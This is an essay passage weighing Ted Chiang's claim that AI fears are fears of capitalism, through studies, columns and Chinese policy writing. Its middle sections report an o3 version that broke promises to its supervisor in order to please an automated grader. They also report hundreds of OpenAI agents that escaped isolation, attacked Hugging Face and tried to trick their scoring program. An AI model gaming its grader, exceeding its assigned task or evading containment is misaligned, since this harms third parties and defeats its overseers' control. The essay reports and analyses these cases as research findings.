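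Ignoring how much computing time the models used, their final scores relative to the experts' doubled about every 15 months across the whole period, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the problems more than the models. A more serious limitation is that every problem in *TasteVal* came ready-made, with a quick and reliable score. Scientists also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and *TasteVal* doesn't test that.

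*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research choices of AI agents with those of human researchers in the same areas. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at identifying the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap, which supports Chiang's view that a civilization is more than a large number of clever individuals. But the human community's choices are the standard in this comparison, so an agent would get no credit for a better idea that nobody had pursued.

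The title of Chiang's 2021 essay is now hard to defend if taken literally. AI systems choose experiments that improve other AI systems, and Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports that AI already automates a large amount of research inside the leading companies. His doubts about an unlimited explosion have held up better, since neither study found AI systems producing fundamentally new ideas at an accelerating rate. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, arguing that superintelligence still requires many key innovations. He may be right, but he is predicting the course of research that AI systems now partly do themselves.

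Commercial pressure explains part of this progress. Companies invest in AI systems that do research because better models earn money, and a researcher at a thirtieth of the price appeals to employers who want to cut costs. But a public laboratory that trained the same model would get the same ability. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models to choose good experiments, in which case the skill is a by-product of making them more capable in general.

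### Do real AI systems have insight?

Chiang thought it odd that a brilliant AI could never question what it was doing, but this seems less odd if the AI can know that people would object without caring. It could fully understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberry fields and plant them anyway. Chiang's own account of corporations allows for this, since he thinks the people in charge are capable of insight but don't act on it.

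*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The researchers studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training strengthens whatever scores well. They trained copies of the model on invented documents, teaching some that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and teaching others the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

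A version from late in the training run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became much more sensitive to the grader during training. It often did what the grader rewarded even when its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. These were unreleased versions in an artificial situation, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. But the model could evidently identify what its developers wanted and do something else.

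Chiang could say that this is how a company behaves when it chases its share price. The likeness is real, but Højmark and colleagues attribute the behavior to the training method, in which pleasing the grader earns a high score on many different tasks. A university that trained a model the same way would risk the same result. Commercial pressure contributes less directly, by encouraging companies to use a lot of reinforcement learning.

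A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

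The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent, however, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the findings, includes that agent's reasoning. So some of these systems can do what Chiang means by insight, but he was wrong to expect that anything clever enough to be dangerous would do it reliably.

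The incident also bears on Chiang's argument about civilization, because the agents began to accumulate knowledge collectively, which he had treated as something civilizations do. They built on one another's discoveries, copied useful conventions for sending messages, and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But they did this for only a few days and to get a passing grade, which is far from an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt adds in his own summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

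Profit wasn't the agents' aim, and a government laboratory that gave similar agents the same impossible tasks might have had the same trouble. Commercial pressure could still help explain why OpenAI ran so many agents without containing them properly. The investigators can't settle this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers leading the work.

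## How others use the claim, and whether another system would be safer

Chiang's claim first spread as a remark about power and inequality, with little attention to machines that might escape human control. In May 2021 the blog Boing Boing published it alongside other extracts from the interview. In one, Chiang says that technology eventually becomes cheap enough for everyone, while magic in stories stays with a special few. In another, he complains that superheroes protect the status quo and do almost nothing about the injustices of the state. The blog's writer presented the remark about AI as a continuation of these ideas.

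Other people use the claim as a slogan about work. One blog post about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, sets it beside a line warning that bosses, rather than robots, are coming for your job. Jason Kottke, whose blog reprinted Chiang's answer in 2021, was still quoting the sentence in February 2026. Uses like these fit the danger reading on jobs, but have no bearing on whether a machine could be dangerous by itself.

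People who quote Chiang's claim keep the word "most" more often than one might expect. Boing Boing kept it, and so did Schneier and Sanders, though they dropped "I tend to think". Headlines tend to omit it, as Kottke's did in 2021 and the title of the reissued interview did. But including the word doesn't always preserve the meaning. Olsen quotes Chiang accurately, "most" included, but presents the remark as a further argument about the intelligence explosion, which makes it sound like a reason not to worry about superintelligence.

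*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists Chiang's 2017 essay in its references. This is weak evidence that its authors consider him a sceptic, because the references include replies to sceptics as well as sceptical articles such as "Don't Fear the Terminator".

### Klein's two amendments

Ezra Klein developed Chiang's claim further than anyone else who quoted it. His February 2023 *New York Times* column, which the left-wing site Portside republished as *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?*, quotes the claim in full and amends it twice.

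Klein wrote just after his colleague Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The chatbot called itself Sydney, talked about stealing nuclear codes, and told Roose that his marriage was dull and that it loved him. Many readers found this frightening. Klein was less alarmed, because Roose had asked about its "shadow self" and the system had used countless stories about sinister computers to predict what he wanted to hear. Its answers gave Roose what he asked for but embarrassed Microsoft.

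Klein asked whom these machines will serve, and his answer was whoever pays for them. He called this a more banal alignment problem than the paperclip maximizer, and perhaps a more pressing one. Companies put chatbots into search engines first, although the systems were bad at facts, because search advertising earns a lot of money. Advertising is persuasion, and Klein was more afraid of a Bing that had his personal data and quietly manipulated him for an advertiser than of a Sydney that acted out a science fiction story.

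This version of the danger reading is persuasive, but it assumes that the companies can make their machines obey. Whom a machine serves matters most when it reliably serves someone. Klein expected Microsoft to patch its chatbot until it served Microsoft's interests. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 served neither OpenAI's interests nor anyone else's, and OpenAI had not found a patch that prevented this.

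Klein's first amendment to the claim was that there is "plenty to worry about when the state controls technology, too". Chiang would probably agree, since he had told Klein that in developed countries the state's injustices are far more serious than ordinary crime. But the amendment weakens Chiang's claim. Someone who fears that the police will use AI to watch them is afraid of power, and would be just as afraid if the police had bought nothing from a private company.

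At the end of the column, Klein amends the claim a second time, suggesting that most fears about capitalism are really fears about "our inability to regulate capitalism". He points out that few airplanes crash and most food is safe to eat, though companies make both for profit. Governments have imposed society's values on those markets, but he worries that they will wait too long to do the same with AI, until the winners are rich enough to resist any rules.

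Klein's revision explains the Denmark comparison better than Chiang's original, because Denmark has kept its markets and regulated them. It also moves the discussion from how people feel to what a government could do. But as a claim about fears, it adds a second guess to Chiang's. If 60% of fears about AI were about capitalism, and 60% of those were about regulation, only 36% of fears about AI would be about regulation, which is less than half.

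### Dismissing the fear of extinction

Some critics argue for the dismissive reading in ways that Chiang did not. They criticize talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) calls such talk "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan argues that the loudest warnings come from people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are building the systems they warn about, and that the warnings make them look like the guardians humanity needs. Meanwhile, O'Sullivan argues, governments set up task forces for hypothetical future systems and neglect warehouse workers whose movements are already dictated by algorithms.

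In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe the fear as a moral panic, the sociological term for public outrage that far exceeds the harm behind it. In the classic case, politicians and newspapers scapegoat a marginal group. With AI, Luccioni and LaCroix argue, the industry itself spreads the alarm, because calling a product capable of destroying civilization makes it seem powerful and so raises its market value. Protesters who treat AI as a single menacing agent end up helping to advertise the product.

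Chiang took the opposite view of motives in 2017, when he argued that the technologists' fear was sincere. If it is, exposing who profits from it won't make it go away. The profit also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger.

Calling the fear a panic is also circular. Outrage is excessive only if the danger is small, so the label assumes that the danger is small. To show that it is, the two papers would need an argument about what machines can do, like the one Chiang at least attempted in his essay on the intelligence explosion.

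Luccioni and LaCroix are more convincing about the word "AI", which people use for particular models, whole industries and machines that don't exist yet. Posters at protests against AI show killer robots, surveillance cameras, and figures for how much water chatbots use, and a person holding a poster about water may have no opinion on superintelligence. This is a problem for Chiang too, because if "AI" covers all of these, a claim about most fears of AI depends heavily on how someone sorts those fears.

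### Accepting both dangers

People can fear both companies and machines. In a 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the companies make the machines more dangerous, and he summed up the conflict as capitalism versus humanity. When friends on the left told him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he said this didn't reassure him. Chiang had drawn the same comparison in 2017 and concluded that the superintelligent machine was imaginary, but Lovely concluded that people who already distrust corporations should be especially worried about corporations that are building a superintelligence.

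His argument depends on competition. Suppose a company could make its next model somewhat safer by testing it for another six months. The company alone would suffer from the delay, losing customers, investors and staff to its rivals. Everyone on Earth would benefit from a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, but the benefit would be small if the rivals didn't slow down too. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and pollution is the usual example.

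A recent case is *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), by the media scholar Nick Couldry in Jacobin. In September 2026 a safety officer at OpenAI and a developer at Anthropic resigned because they thought their companies weren't taking the risk to human survival seriously. Couldry writes that such fears "were not hype", and cites as an example a blog post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to check on its models by reading their written reasoning. He also discussed recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. He wanted to pace this process rather than stop it, on the ground that it "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

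Couldry calls this reasoning a symptom and capitalism the disease. Pachocki's remark clearly shows the competitive pressure, since he described a serious danger and gave competition as the reason to continue. But three weeks later OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, so a company can stop when the danger looks bad enough. Couldry doubts that a company would do the same if more money were at stake.

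His definition of the disease is also broader than capitalism. It covers computing that serves corporate profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency, and a government could pursue the last two even in a country with no private companies.

Lovely has since extended his argument in a book, *Obsolete* (2026). He asks why people allow a transformation that almost nobody wants, and answers that they don't know it is happening, don't believe it will work, or don't think they can stop it. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book also in *Jacobin*, stresses that Lovely treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy, in which a tiny group with enormous resources is trying to replace everyone else's labor. Lovely points out that AI companies have been candid about this ambition.

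The reviewer opens with a friend, a software engineer, who dreads his colleagues asking why he doesn't just give a hard problem to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He still has his job, but he minds that nobody treats him as an authority any more and that he feels interchangeable. Chiang could fairly say that the company's "AI-first" policy caused this. But Danish unemployment benefits wouldn't help him, and an engineer in a public laboratory might feel the same if the machine were better at the work.

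People who blame the economy disagree about what to do. Couldry thinks the danger is reason enough to halt development. Schneier and Sanders propose taxes, antitrust enforcement and wider duties for corporations, but don't want to slow AI down. Chiang's claim can't settle this disagreement, because the right response depends on how dangerous the machines themselves are.

### Would a system without capitalists be safer?

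When Lovely announced his 2024 story on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the race to build AI isn't unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. It wasn't careful either. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The commenter added that the Chinese state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and directs or provides some of the investment, for reasons of security and national strength that would remain without markets.

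Lovely accepted that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build very capable AI, and said the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to him. But he thought governments would feel this pressure less than companies. A company that can replace its workers with software stands to gain enormously. A government also has to consider stability, popular support and its reputation abroad, all of which mass unemployment threatens. It is also more likely to pay to reduce a risk to the whole population, while a company can leave that expense to others.

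This is a reasonable account of a government in peacetime. It works less well for a government that believes it is in an arms race, because military advantage is one of the aims it balances and can easily outweigh the rest. A government would also suffer only part of the harm from a global disaster, since most of the victims would be foreigners. Two rival states can therefore end up like two rival companies, each unwilling to wait because the other might not.

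Another commenter argued more narrowly that AI gets built faster under capitalism, because investors who expect huge returns will buy computers on a vast scale, while officials wouldn't get rich from ordering the same purchases. The first commenter agreed about the speed but thought the difference was too small to make the economic system the main issue for existential risk. The difference probably is that small when a state feels threatened. The US government's Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years without investors seeking a profit.

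The Soviet accidents also suggest that ownership matters less than whether anyone outside an organisation can restrain it. The Soviet state ran the reactors, employed the inspectors and controlled the newspapers. Klein's amendment about regulation applies to such a state at least as well as to a company, and arguably better, since hardly anyone can regulate an unwilling government.

Schneier and Sanders offer a more hopeful example in Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public computers, using hydropower and properly licensed data. Its developers have no reason to maximize profit, so Apertus shows that people can build AI for other purposes, as Chiang has long wanted to believe. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of frontier AI, because its developers could be careful partly by not competing to build the most advanced models, and their restraint doesn't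 slow those who are.

### A Communist Party journal fears for human survival

An essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, is hard to reconcile with Chiang's claim. *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, signed Qing Yuan and published on 16 November 2026, discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, then turns to something it calls more alarming. It says that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It also warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website kept this warning in a shorter version published eleven days later, so the warning is unlikely to have been a mistake.

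This is almost exactly the fear Klein asked Chiang about in 2021, and it comes from an institution that officially opposes capitalism. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Only two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) had reported that Beijing rejected American warnings as "fearmongering" and worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

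Chiang could reply that China is capitalist enough for his argument, since it has private AI companies that compete hard. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, describes how Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu each released large models in quick succession, priced at a fraction of what comparable American models cost to use. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist treats self-improvement as a straightforward idea. If competition pushes American companies to take risks, it presumably pushes Chinese companies to do so too.

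This reply helps the danger reading, but it broadens the target of Chiang's complaint, which was capitalism as the United States practises it. If "capitalism" also covers an economy in which a communist party directs much of the investment, it covers nearly every economy on Earth, and there is no country left where anyone could test whether capitalism makes the difference.

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website published *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026) by Zhong Yan, a Party commentator. Zhong adopts the danger reading, blaming insufficient attention to safety on America's market-led policy. But he also explains the attack with the paperclip story, as the work of a capable machine pursuing a single goal without malice, and he criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation. He doesn't say why competition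 among Chinese companies should be any safer.

One could instead try to explain the Party's fear as Chiang explained Silicon Valley's. The Party has spent decades making sure that nothing escapes its control, and *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve that control. Perhaps the technologists imagine AI as a ruthless company, while the Party imagines it as a disobedient subject. But this explanation is as easy to invent as the ones Scott Alexander made fun of, and one could offer it whether or not AI was dangerous.

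*Qiushi*'s warning counts against the theory that talk of extinction is only marketing, since the journal has no American models to sell, but it doesn't prove the danger is real. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had drawn attention in China, so the *Qiushi* essay may partly repeat what Americans had already written. The Party also has its own uses for the warning. The essay argues that no country can handle such risks alone, then promotes the United Nations and a new AI organisation in Shanghai and condemns unilateral export controls.

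Rivals with very different economies can share the fear of AI. In July the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) described the major powers as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, and in November Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on some "joint guardrails". But agreeing that AI is dangerous doesn't remove the reason to race to develop it. *Qiushi*'s essay recommends that countries begin with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, where they distrust each other least, and leave harder subjects for later.
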